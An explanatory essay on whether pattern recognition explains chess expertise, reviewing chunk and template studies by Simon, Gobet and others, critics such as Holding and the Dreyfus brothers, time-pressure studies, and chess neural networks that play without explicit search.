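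Even the sufficiency claim is narrower than Simon's argument about intuition requires. He needed a program that could perform as an expert does using only stored patterns and the knowledge attached to them. EPAM II had little else, but it learned nonsense syllables rather than an expert skill. EPAM IV did match an expert, DD, but in addition to its net it had his strategy, his retrieval structure and a search through memory by association. Richman and colleagues say explicitly that neither the slots nor the familiar chunks alone could have produced his performance.

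## What does a chess master recognise?

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players of different strengths choose a move. He found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and that the two groups did not differ much in how far ahead they looked or what rules of thumb guided their search. But masters mostly looked at good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

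A memory test did separate the two groups. De Groot showed each player an unfamiliar position from a master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then asked the player to rebuild it from memory on another board. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93 per cent of the pieces correctly after looking for 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest player in the study, still a strong amateur, barely got half.

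Simon took this to mean that much of the master's advantage arises in the first few seconds, before there is time for much search. He assumed that short-term memory holds only about five chunks, so a master who remembers more than twenty pieces must remember them in groups of four or five.

### Three players and five seconds

Chase and Simon (1973) tried to find these groups in *Perception in Chess*. William Chase, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, and Simon tested a master (Hans Berliner), a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. They took middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces and endgames with 12 to 15 from chess books and magazines. They also made random boards by scattering the pieces of a real position over the squares.

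In the recall task, each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Chase and Simon later added nine middle-game positions from a book of chess puzzles. The players' first attempts came out as follows, with the random-board figures read from a graph:

| Player | Middle game, pieces correct | Endgame, pieces correct | Random middle game, pieces correct | Nine further positions |
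|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | about 8 | about 2 | 81% |
| Class A player | about 8 | about 7 | about 2.5 | 49% |
| Beginner | about 4 | about 4 | about 3 | 33% |

The random boards matter most to the argument. If the master had a better memory than other people, he should have done better on these too, but he came last. His advantage depended on the pieces standing roughly where they stand in real games. In endgames he still placed twice as many pieces as the beginner, but his lead over the Class A player shrank to about one piece. He placed only 8 of about 13 pieces, so he had room for a larger lead. Endgames vary more than middle games, so a player is less likely to have stored the groups of pieces that appear in them.

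Sixteen pieces is well below the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's best players had managed. Chase and Simon blamed their choice of positions, some of which came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that he could not get the "sense" of such a position. On the nine further positions, which contained no unfinished exchanges, his score rose from 62 to 81 per cent. This fits the idea that he needed familiar arrangements, but the Class A player and the beginner each gained 15 percentage points on the same positions, almost as much as the master's 19, and the beginner knew few arrangements. The new positions were probably easier for other reasons as well.

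The master recognised the actual game in four of the nine positions, always within the first second. This hardly helped him, as he got 83 per cent of the pieces right in those four and 79 per cent in the rest. So he wasn't relying mainly on his memory of particular games.

### Finding the edges of a chunk

Players cannot report how they group the pieces, so Chase and Simon needed another way to tell where one chunk ends and the next begins. They used a copying task in which the player could glance back at the position as often as he liked, and assumed that he would take in one chunk per glance. A video recording showed that pieces placed without a new glance seldom came more than two seconds apart. When the player did glance back, the gap averaged about three seconds. They then treated a pause of more than two seconds in the recall task as the boundary between two chunks.

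To check independently that this rule was not arbitrary, Chase and Simon recorded whether each piece was related to the one placed before it in any of five ways: one attacked the other, one defended the other, they stood on adjacent squares, they had the same colour, or they were the same kind of piece. About 32 per cent of all possible pairs of pieces have none of these relations. Only 3 per cent of the pairs that players recalled within two seconds of each other had none, compared with 26 per cent of pairs with a longer pause between them, which is not far from chance. The pattern of relations within a single glance in the copying task also closely matched the pattern for short pauses in the recall task (correlation 0.89).

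An experiment that doesn't rely on pauses also supports the idea. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, describe how Frey and Adesman built up a position on a series of slides, adding about four pieces at a time. People remembered more when each slide added a group of related pieces than when it added pieces column by column, or even when the whole position was shown for the same total time.

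Most of the master's chunks were commonplace. Of the 77 that Chase and Simon identified, 60 were pawn chains, castled kings with their surrounding pieces, or clusters of pieces of one colour. The first chunk the master recalled in a middle-game position contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. This is what the theory predicts. But the theory also assumes that everyone has the same short-term memory capacity, so the master should have recalled larger chunks but not more of them. He recalled 7.7 chunks per position, while the other two recalled between five and six.

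Chase and Simon suggested that the master might have organised his chunks into a larger structure, or that he was working out where some of the pieces ought to be. The second possibility is a problem for this kind of test because, as de Groot had pointed out, a person could get more than 44 per cent of the pieces right by setting up an average position from master games. The beginner never scored that high by looking at the board. De Groot's later work suggests that general knowledge of where pieces tend to stand does not explain the masters' advantage, but it may still inflate their scores.

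Because the experiment had only one player at each of three levels, it cannot separate the effect of skill from other differences between the players. The error bars in Chase and Simon's graphs show how much each player's score varied between positions, not how much masters differ from one another. Gobet and Simon also point out that this master was out of practice and performed substantially worse than others in similar tests.

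Chase and Simon also went beyond their data when they wrote that what the player once achieved by "slow, conscious deductive reasoning" now comes from "fast, unconscious perceptual processing". They tested each player at only one stage of his career, so they did not observe anyone's reasoning turn into perception. Their claim is close to Simon's later description of intuition as frozen analysis.

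### Where the figure of 50,000 comes from

Simon's estimate of how many patterns a master knows comes from MAPP, a simulation he wrote with Kevin Gilmartin in 1973. It combined a discrimination net like EPAM's with an earlier simulation of a player's eye movements over the board. MAPP recalled more pieces than the Class A player and fewer than the master. Extrapolating from its performance, Simon and Gilmartin estimated that it would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns to match the best players. Later writers usually quote this as 50,000. Simon and Chase compared the number to the vocabulary of a competent English speaker, and thought it would take at least ten years to learn so many patterns.

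An extrapolation of this kind is very sensitive to small errors. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, trained a later program on grandmaster games, tested it as its net grew to 70,000 nodes, and found that its recall followed a logarithmic curve very closely:

P = a + b log N

Here P is the percentage of pieces recalled, N is the number of nodes in the net, and a and b are constants. To estimate N from a player's score, one has to read the equation backwards:

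N = 10^((P − a)/b)

Each additional percentage point of recall therefore multiplies the number of patterns required. Testing a master who scores slightly higher, or counting correct pieces slightly more generously, can change the estimate by thousands. The original tenfold range reflects this uncertainty better than the single figure.

Dennis Holding, a psychologist who criticised the whole approach, thought that 2,500 chunks might be enough. He reasoned that a player could store a pattern as a set of relations, such as a bishop defended by a pawn, without recording the pieces' colour or location. One chunk would then cover the pattern for either colour, anywhere on the board.

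Gobet and Simon reply that the same pattern can mean different things in different places. A white bishop on e3, defended by a pawn on d2, controls nine squares if the rest of the board is empty. If both pieces move three files to the right and four ranks up, the bishop controls only one. They also found that players recalled fewer pieces when the board was reversed from left to right, which should not happen if chunks ignore location. These points remove the main reason for Holding's lower number, but they don't confirm the higher one. One of Gobet and Simon's later examples comes from a net of 300,000 chunks. The number of patterns a master needs depends heavily on what a program counts as a pattern and how much else the program can do.

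### A small advantage on random boards

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected thirteen experiments in which players saw a random board for ten seconds or less. In twelve of them, the strongest group recalled the positions better than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment. For more than twenty years, textbooks relied on it to claim that masters lose their whole advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

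If skill made no difference, each experiment would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of twelve or more of the thirteen favouring the strongest group would be 14 in 8,192, or about 0.17 per cent. This calculation treats the experiments as independent, although ten of them came from only two research groups. Most of the studies were too small to detect the difference reliably on their own. The difference is roughly one extra piece for every 400 points of Elo rating, the scale that ranks chess players, compared with about five pieces on real positions.

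In one experiment with five-second views, masters put an average of 1.0 piece on a wrong square, compared with 3.4 for Class A players, which suggests that masters were not simply guessing more often. Gobet and Simon's explanation is that a random board sometimes contains a familiar group of two or three pieces by chance, and a player who knows more groups will notice more of them. Their program also recalls slightly more of a random board as its net grows.

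The correction therefore helps Simon's theory, even though it overturns one of its best-known results. The correction is harder to reconcile with Holding's view that masters remember a position by its general themes or as a variation on a typical position. A random board has no themes, so a knowledge of themes should give a master no advantage. Masters may also know the geometry of the board better, for instance which squares are a knight's move apart. This could help them remember even a group of pieces they have never seen.

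### Larger chunks, and the problem of the hand

The players in the 1973 study picked the pieces up by hand, often several at a time. In their 1998 study, Gobet and Simon asked 26 players to rebuild positions on a computer screen, selecting each piece separately with a mouse. After subtracting the time spent moving the mouse, they again found that a limit of about two seconds between placements separated pieces placed within one glance from pieces placed after another glance. Masters recalled 92 per cent of the pieces in real positions, compared with 57 per cent for experts, the rank just below them, and 32 per cent for Class A players.

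The masters' largest chunk in each position averaged nearly 17 pieces, while the median for the 1973 master had been 5. Gobet and Simon suspected that the 1973 master's chunks had seemed smaller because he couldn't hold enough pieces in his hand. If he had to stop in the middle of a large chunk to pick up more, the pause would have made it look like two chunks.

Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested this by having the same twelve players use both a screen and a physical board. The players recalled the same proportion of pieces either way, but the masters' largest chunks averaged 14.8 pieces on the screen and 7.5 on the physical board. Players recalled an average of fewer than three chunks per position on the screen, while the masters and club players recalled between four and five on the physical board.

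This supports the explanation, since the equipment changed the apparent chunks without changing how much people remembered. It also suggests caution about chunks themselves, because if a different way of moving pieces can double a chunk's size, the two-second rule measures the equipment as well as the player's memory. The hand can't fully explain chunk size either, because Gobet and Clarkson had expected it to limit chunks to four or five pieces, and 7.5 is well above that.

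They also asked the players to draw rings around the groups of pieces that seemed to belong together. If chunks are real units, the rings should match them. But the ringed groups in real positions averaged only 3.9 pieces, compared with 9.8 for chunks in the copying task, and only about a third of the chunks matched a ring. Gobet and Clarkson suggest that the players were tired and interpreted the instructions in different ways. Earlier similar studies had found a better match. The evidence that a master's memory contains groups of related pieces is stronger than the evidence for where any particular group ends.

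### Templates

Chess players must store some information about a position in long-term memory within seconds, yet in EPAM a new chunk takes about eight seconds to learn. If they held the position only in short-term memory, a few seconds of other work should erase it. In 1976 Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them another task during the wait. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent. Finding the best move in a different position did not significantly reduce recall either. Players can also look at several boards one after another and remember a good deal of four or five of them.

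According to Gobet and Simon's template theory, some chunks develop into templates. A template has a core of pieces that are nearly always present in a certain type of position, and slots for the details that vary. Their example in *Five Seconds or Sixty?* has a core of thirteen pieces, including white pawns on c4 and e4 and a black bishop on g7. Its slots can record, for example, where the white king stands or what occupies a particular square. Five slots are filled, so this single template accounts for eighteen pieces.

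Templates develop from the same kind of discrimination net as ordinary chunks. A player who studies many games from one opening learns a large common pattern, with branches below it for the different ways the position can continue. When several of those branches test the same square or the same kind of piece, the program turns that square or piece into a slot. No one has to design the slots in advance, whereas DD prepared the retrieval structure for his digits beforehand.

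The program CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures) implements this theory. It moves a simulated eye over the board and uses its net to sort the pieces near each point it looks at. It keeps up to three chunks in short-term memory, always including the largest it has found so far. It takes 8 seconds to add a new chunk to the net, 2 seconds to add information to an existing chunk, and a quarter of a second to fill a slot. Gobet's 1998 account gives about 1 second, rather than 2, for adding information to a chunk.

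These times largely determine what CHREST can do in a five-second test. It cannot learn a new chunk and can extend at most two existing ones, but it could in principle fill twenty slots. Filling the five slots in the example would take 1.25 seconds, whereas storing the same five details as new chunks would take 40 seconds. Almost everything the program recalls after five seconds therefore depends on knowledge it already had, either as complete chunks or as templates with room for the new details.

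Slots also limit the number of patterns a master has to store. If every eighteen-piece arrangement had to be stored as a separate chunk, most would be useless, because the exact arrangement would hardly ever recur. With a template, the master stores the common part once and fills in the rest each time.

Templates change what recognition means in Simon's account. With a template, his cook could judge a recipe that was new to her by recognising the type of dish and then noting what is unusual about this one. But the second step takes in new information, so her judgement involves a little more than retrieving something familiar.

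Templates also fit how masters describe a position they have just seen. Masters often name an opening or a plan but almost never mention small clusters of defending pieces. De Groot and Gobet suggest that the clusters are too obvious for masters to notice, or that masters have no words for them. Simon's theory needs some explanation of this kind, since he held that people are unaware of how they recognise things. But masters would also not mention the clusters if they did not use them, so the evidence for clusters has to come from the recall experiments.

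One result is hard to explain with templates. Pertti Saariluoma assembled boards from quarters of four different games, leaving each quarter in its original place. No single template should fit such a board, yet players recalled it about as well as a real position. Ordinary chunks explain this easily. The result suggests that templates may matter less in five-second recall than the theory implies, at least for some players.

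### From one second to sixty

Gobet and Simon tested the time costs by showing positions to twenty players for between 1 and 60 seconds. They described each group's recall with a curve:

P = 100 − Be^(−c(t − 1))

P is the percentage of pieces correct after t seconds. At one second the exponential term equals 1, so a player recalls 100 − B per cent. The constant c then gives the rate at which the player picks up what is still missing. Dividing 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, by c gives the time it takes to halve the missing part:

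| Group | Real positions: recall after 1 second | Real positions: time to halve the rest | Random boards: recall after 1 second | Random boards: time to halve the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 71% | 1.6 seconds | 19% | 39 seconds |
| Experts | 34% | 9 seconds | 15% | 58 seconds |
| Class A players | 25% | 21 seconds | 9% | about 2 minutes |

Masters remember about as much after one second as experts do after ten. They also gain more from each additional second, as expected if they were filling template slots while the others were still looking for familiar groups. On random boards, where templates almost never apply, even masters are slow. The masters' rate on real positions is uncertain, however, because there were only five masters and their scores at ten seconds varied widely. The data are consistent with a halving time anywhere from about one to eight seconds.

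Gobet and Simon report that CHREST closely matches the human results for both kinds of board. Other simulations reproduce where players look in the first few seconds, how their chunks overlap and which relations link the pieces. Together, these results are broader evidence than a single recall score. The program's main timing values come from earlier work on EPAM, so Gobet and Simon did not choose them just to fit chess. CHREST's account of interference is less complete. In 1998 Gobet noted that the program did not yet include lasting activation of templates, which might explain how players recover a position after it seems to have left short-term memory.

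### The rival explanation

In 1995 Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed another explanation for how experts remember so much, which they called long-term working memory. In their theory, experts learn to store new information directly in long-term memory, along with cues that let them find it again. They suggested that a strong chess player has a mental board of 64 squares, can attach each piece to its square, and can also link the position to patterns already in memory. Charness's result fits this theory, because the position would already be in long-term memory when the interfering task begins.

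Both theories grew out of Chase and Ericsson's work on memory for digits, and an early version of CHREST had a general retrieval structure rather like the mental board. Gobet and Simon later replaced it with many separate templates. A mental board should work for any arrangement of pieces, while a template works only for positions of its own type.

Gobet argues that the evidence favours templates. To store all 32 pieces in five seconds, a player would have to attach each one to its square in about 160 milliseconds, whereas the other experts Ericsson studied needed at least a second per item. A player who could work that fast should also do very well on random boards, but masters place only about 5.5 pieces correctly after seeing one for five seconds. The theory avoids this prediction if players attach whole patterns to the mental board instead of single pieces. But then recall depends mostly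 on recognising the patterns, which brings the theory close to Simon's.

Gobet helped create template theory, so he is not a neutral judge of Ericsson and Kintsch's theory. They did not say how long each step takes, and some of the predictions he tests are his own reading of their theory. It is still fair to criticise the theory for this lack of detail, because it leaves the theory compatible with very different results.

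Saariluoma tested players at blindfold chess, in which they follow a game without seeing the board. He dictated moves at two seconds each and asked where the pieces were after fifteen moves. Masters were almost perfect when the moves came from a real game, and also when he had chosen legal moves at random. When the random moves could break the rules of chess, they located less than 20 per cent of the pieces. If masters could picture any piece on any square equally well, they should have followed illegal moves almost as easily as legal ones. Gobet's explanation is that random legal moves lead away from familiar positions only gradually, so masters still find chunks they recognise, while illegal moves soon destroy those chunks. By the twenty-fifth move, masters could place only about 60 per cent of the pieces in the legal random games, compared with nearly 90 per cent in real games.

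## Does recognising patterns explain how an expert chooses what to do?

A player who could rebuild any chess position from memory might still not know what to play. Simon's theory therefore needs a link between the patterns masters recognise and the moves they make, and evidence that masters use this link during games.

### From a pattern to a move

Productions, rules that tie patterns to actions, link recognition to choice. Chase and Simon explain in a 1973 passage, quoted in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018), that recognising a pattern brings an associated move into short-term memory "for consideration". Gobet and Chassy give the example of a pawn structure on the king's side that makes a player think of an attack with a bishop sacrifice.

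To check a suggested move, the player makes it in the "mind's eye", an imagined picture of the board, and looks at the result. The imagined position may contain familiar patterns that are not on the real board. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998), Gobet and Simon quote Chase and Simon: "These patterns in turn will suggest new moves, and the search continues."

Recognising patterns would explain how people can search at all. With thirty legal moves in each position, there are 27,000 ways to play the next three moves, counting each side's move separately. If familiar patterns suggest only three moves in each position, a player has 27 sequences to consider.

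Strong players do find good moves quickly. Gobet and Chassy cite a study in which a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5 per cent. This does not show how the grandmaster found the moves. Gobet and Simon cite a more informative finding by Pertti Saariluoma, that when a position contained both a short but unusual solution and a longer stereotyped one, players tended to choose the longer one. A player who searched without using patterns would be more likely to find the short solution first.

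### Playing with little time

Recognition takes less than a second, whereas search takes longer the further ahead a player looks. Several researchers have therefore studied how well people play when they have little time.

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) compared players' ordinary ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. That averages 7.5 seconds per move, according to innovations-report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger*. In three samples of tournaments, blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

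The best players at slow chess are mostly the best at fast chess, as Simon's theory predicts. But a correlation compares players with one another, so it would stay high even if they all played much worse in blitz. It would also stay high if the players who search best in three minutes also searched best in seven seconds.

Burns also predicted that a lack of time would narrow the gaps between players, but less so among stronger players, and his data supported this too. However, in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) concluded that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. They found that differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits became tighter, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. Fast games may also be less predictable for reasons that have little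 to do with search, such as players running out of time in winning positions.

Comparing a player with himself avoids some of these problems. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search*, studied Garry Kasparov's simultaneous matches against national teams of four to eight players. He had much less time per move than in a tournament, yet he performed only about 100 rating points lower. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more to skill at this level than looking ahead does.

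Van Harreveld and colleagues doubt that Kasparov would have called the loss slight, because it would have dropped him from first in the world to about tenth. By the standard Elo formula, a player with a 100-point advantage should score about 64 per cent. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Gobet later added four more matches in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* and reported a median performance of 2682, with the middle half of the results spanning about 200 points.

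Gobet was replying to a 2003 study of many grandmasters by Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst. They used games from six years of a tournament in Monaco, where players had less than 30 seconds per move on average and played some games blindfold. They compared these with classical games between the same players, at about three minutes per move. They counted a move as a blunder if a computer program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice.

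The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. At forty moves a game, a player blundered about once in five classical games and once in every three or four rapid ones. Chabris and Hearst took the difference as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed.

Gobet draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The players had less than a sixth of the time, but blunders rose by only 36.5 per cent, or by less than 0.2 percentage points as a share of all moves. He argues that if their skill depended mainly on search, cutting it this much should have harmed their play more. He also points out that the program detects only gross errors, while top players often lose through small ones that add up. But this weakens his own argument as well, because faster play may have produced many small errors that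 the program missed.

Gobet's argument also assumes that a player who depends on search would suffer badly from having less of it, which may not be true because search has diminishing returns. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a 2026 program that combines a neural network with search. With 100,000 searches per move, it reaches a rating of 3,251. It loses only 137 points with a tenth as many searches, but 1,593 with none. So a player could depend heavily on search and still lose little from a large cut in thinking time. However, the program's first few searches help it much more than its last, and people examine far fewer positions, so a similar cut might hurt them more. Until we know how quickly the benefit of search levels off in people, we can't infer much from Kasparov's 100 points or the extra blunders in Monaco.

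The average time per move is also misleading. Chang and Lane report that, in their earlier research, speed-chess players made most moves very quickly and spent a lot of time on the important ones. Stronger players also calculated more and better than weaker ones. Kasparov may well have divided his time the same way.

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, found a similar pattern in more than 12 million games. They compared the moves that the chess program Stockfish preferred after a shallow search and after a deep one. Players thought longer when the deeper search improved the choice more, and this relationship was stronger among better players. So even in fast games, players have time to search where it is most useful. But a player has to realise that a position needs thought before thinking about it much, and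 this may itself depend on recognition.

Chess players make much worse moves when their time has almost run out. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, a study from 2026, people's moves were on average 0.60 of a pawn worse than the best available when they had plenty of time, and 1.36 pawns worse when time was critically short. Positions reached in time trouble may also be harder, so the study includes a network that imitates human play and takes the clock into account. When the researchers changed only the clock, from full to 2 per cent of the starting time, the network's blunder rate rose from 5.2 to 8.8 per cent. In a three-minute game, 2 per cent leaves less than four seconds for all the remaining moves, which may interfere with recognition as well as search.

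### Does recognition stop at the first position?

Dennis Holding thought that Simon had overestimated the number of patterns a master knows. He also argued that recognition could not explain skill because it applied only to the position on the board. In his theory, which he called SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), players improve by searching better and judging the resulting positions better, with the help of general knowledge.

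Gobet and Simon reply that Holding misread the theory, since Chase and Simon had said explicitly that players recognise new patterns at each position they imagine. They are right about the text, but that doesn't establish that players really do this. An experiment by Holding and Reynolds seemed to show that recognition was unnecessary. They gave random positions to players ranging from novices to experts. The better players remembered the positions no better after a few seconds, but they were still better at finding good moves.

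According to Gobet and Simon, a memory test on the first position gives little information about the patterns that appear later in the search. A few sensible moves from a random position may lead to a more familiar one. This could be true, but it needs evidence. Researchers could ask players to think aloud and check whether the positions they reach contain more familiar patterns than the ones they started from.

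Holding also thought that most of the chunks Chase and Simon had found were too small to suggest useful moves, and that many consisted only of pawns. Gobet and Simon accept part of the point about size, which the later theory of templates addresses. But they think he underestimated pawns. A player can judge from the pawn structure where the other pieces belong. For example, a knight is often well placed in front of an isolated enemy pawn.

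They complain in turn that SEEK does not explain how a master knows so quickly where to search. Gobet's own model, SEARCH, combines pattern recognition with search. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* explains that templates can help search by letting a player store information quickly and by making up for details that fade from the mind's eye. They also let the player search among types of position as well as among moves.

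In this model, recognition can lengthen a search, because familiar patterns suggest further moves to examine, or shorten it, because they let the player judge a position without searching further. The model predicts that stronger players search somewhat deeper on average, which agrees with the data. For a player with 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster, it predicts that 62 per cent of the moves considered come from templates, 23 per cent from other chunks and 15 per cent from general rules of thumb. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions, and SEARCH calculates them without playing chess.

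### Many patterns, one move

Hubert Dreyfus had been criticising Simon's work on chess since the 1960s. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) pointed out that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. He argued that such programs lacked "fringe consciousness", a background awareness of the situation that directs a person's attention without step-by-step search.

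Later, he and his brother Stuart raised a more specific problem for the theory of chunks. A chess position contains several chunks, and each may suggest a different move, so the theory has to explain how the player chooses between them. Gobet and Chassy admit that the problem is even worse, because a single chunk may suggest several moves.

Researchers who build production systems call this conflict resolution, and they have several methods for it. Gobet and Jansen tried one in 1994 in a program called CHUMP (CHUnks and Moves Patterns), which had one discrimination net for patterns of pieces and another for moves. By studying positions from master games, it learned which moves went with which patterns. To choose a move, it counted how many of the patterns it recognised were linked to each move, and also took account of how often it had seen each move with each pattern. A pawn move linked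 to one pattern may therefore beat a knight move linked to two, if masters played the pawn move much more often when its pattern was present.

CHUMP therefore answers the Dreyfuses' objection in principle, and it is the closest thing in this literature to the program that Simon's argument requires. But it played weakly. Gobet and Chassy attribute this to its inability to look ahead, and add that it had learned only a small part of what an expert knows. It had patterns of pieces but no plans, concepts or tactical tricks. A program with more of this knowledge could play well by recognition alone if missing knowledge was CHUMP's main problem, but not if the main problem was the lack of search.

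CHUMP's results slightly favour the second explanation. It did better in positions that call for general judgement, such as deciding where a piece will be useful in the long run, than in tactical positions, where overlooking one reply can ruin a plan. Players usually describe this general judgement as intuitive. So recognition may explain much of what they call intuition without being enough to play chess well.

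### Does the expert see an undivided whole?

The Dreyfus brothers also objected to chunks as such. They believed that an expert stores a position as "an unanalyzable whole", and that breaking it into features misses what makes the expert's response fluent. This belongs to their theory of how people acquire a skill, which has five stages:

1. A novice follows rules that ignore the context, such as the textbook values of the chess pieces.
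2. An advanced beginner has enough experience to notice features that depend on the situation.
3. A competent person organises decisions into a hierarchy and plans consciously.
4. A proficient person sees at once what matters, but still works out what to do about it.
5. An expert both understands the situation and responds to it intuitively.

Patricia Benner found some support for these stages in nursing through group interviews, observation and detailed personal histories. Apart from her work, the Dreyfuses relied mostly on anecdotes and on readers' experience of their own skills.

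Gobet and Chassy list several kinds of evidence against the Dreyfuses' theory. Experts in physics think about problems more abstractly than novices do, whereas the Dreyfuses thought that people move from abstract rules to concrete experience as they become experts. A person may also be an expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. The Dreyfuses accepted this, but it makes it hard to say which of their stages the person has reached.

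The theory also gives too small a role to conscious thought. The Dreyfuses described a chess master who had to add up numbers while playing and still did well against a slightly weaker master. They gave few details of this informal test, so it is hard to judge. In a larger controlled experiment, Robbins and colleagues found that players chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied their attention. The experiment used tactical positions, so it leaves open whether positional judgement needs less attention.

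Experts' fluency can also hide serious errors. Jansen found that even world-class grandmasters took, on average, four times as many moves as necessary to win with king and queen against king and rook, and would often only have drawn. Chess textbooks treat this ending as elementary.

Dreyfus had also argued that programs based on search could not reach expert level in a game as complex as chess. The computer Deep Blue refuted this in 1997 by defeating Kasparov. Its victory doesn't show how Kasparov thought, so a theory of human intuition could still be correct.

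The evidence on chunks is more relevant to whether experts see wholes. Masters recognise small groups of pieces even on random boards, where no familiar whole exists, and their eyes move from one part of a position to another. Gobet and Chassy accept that masters sometimes perceive the entire board as a unit, but think the mind builds this unit from smaller patterns, as template theory describes. This explains the experience of seeing a whole while still allowing the whole to be analysed. But most of the supporting evidence comes from memory tests, and players may use the overall character of a position more when choosing a move than when rebuilding the position.

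Gobet (2012), in *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, argues that Montero and Evans go too far in the opposite direction by claiming that even intuitive moves are rational, in the sense that players can justify them. In his view, experts combine intuition with deliberate search, and perception contributes to both.

### Answers that nobody has stored

De Groot's objection, that intuition can also combine familiar elements into new solutions, is harder to answer. Mintzberg pressed a similar objection in management.

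Simon's theory can explain some new solutions. A player may recognise one pattern, imagine the move it suggests, recognise another pattern in the resulting position, and continue until the sequence as a whole is new. But this is a search, even if a short one, and the player will often be aware of it. The theory is less able to explain a new answer that comes to mind at once. CHUMP could weigh the moves its patterns suggested, but it could not suggest a move that had not been linked to any of its patterns.

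One possible reply is that such answers are rare, and that most moves that look new are familiar ones in slightly different positions. Nobody in this debate seems to have counted them. However, machines now routinely give quick, good answers to positions they have never encountered.

### Neural networks that play without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first known as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to play chess without explicit search. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced about 15 billion estimates. The network learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move alone. To play, it makes a prediction for each legal move and chooses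 the move with the highest. The program never generates the opponent's replies.

The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It reached only 2299 against other programs, so the first figure may overstate its general strength. It solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in its training, so it could not have remembered most of the answers. Most such puzzles depend on tactics, so the network was not limited to positional judgement, as CHUMP largely was.

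*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a later network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. BT4 beat a player rated above 2100 by five games to nil, using a single pass through the network for each move.

In one respect, these results closely fit Simon's 1987 description of intuition as analysis "frozen into habit". Stockfish did the analysis, and the network learned to respond quickly with something close to Stockfish's conclusions. But the network learned a way of calculating them that also works for new positions, rather than storing each one and looking it up. This is closer to de Groot's idea of intuition than to an indexed encyclopedia.

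Because researchers can turn a program's search off completely, they can also measure directly how much it adds, which they cannot do with Kasparov. *CHSM8* (2026) provides one such comparison, for a network called ChessLFM, and Ruoss and colleagues provide two others:

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessLFM | 1687 | 2001 | about 310 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |
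| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 1658 | 3251 | 1,593 |

The ratings come from different scales, so only the gains within each row are meaningful, and the programs did very different amounts of search. Still, all the gains are much larger than Kasparov's loss of about 100 points. Kasparov could still search a little in his simultaneous games, so this comparison does not prove that Simon was wrong about people. But it suggests that Kasparov's results are much better evidence of the value of extra search than of how he would have played with none.

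Other networks predict what people will play. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network called Maia-3 on online blitz games. Without search, it predicts 57.1 per cent of people's moves in a test that leaves out openings and severe time pressure. Adding search to Allie, which held the previous record, raised its accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent. So a single quick computation can predict many of people's choices in fast games. But the networks may have learned the results of players' search as well as their first impressions, because the training data contain only the moves they finally made.

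### Looking ahead inside the network

A network without explicit search might still look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela's network, using tactical positions with one clearly best line of play. They altered the network's internal activity on individual squares and measured how its choice of move changed. The effect was unusually large on squares where later moves in the best line would land. The network evidently used information about future moves to choose the present one.

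They did not test whether it compares different lines, which would be closer to search in the ordinary sense. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies a lot between positions.

Leela's look-ahead does not always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which Leela's network finds the solution partway through its computation but then chooses a wrong move. It concludes that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. The players in Saariluoma's study similarly chose a familiar solution when a better one was available, although the causes may be quite different.

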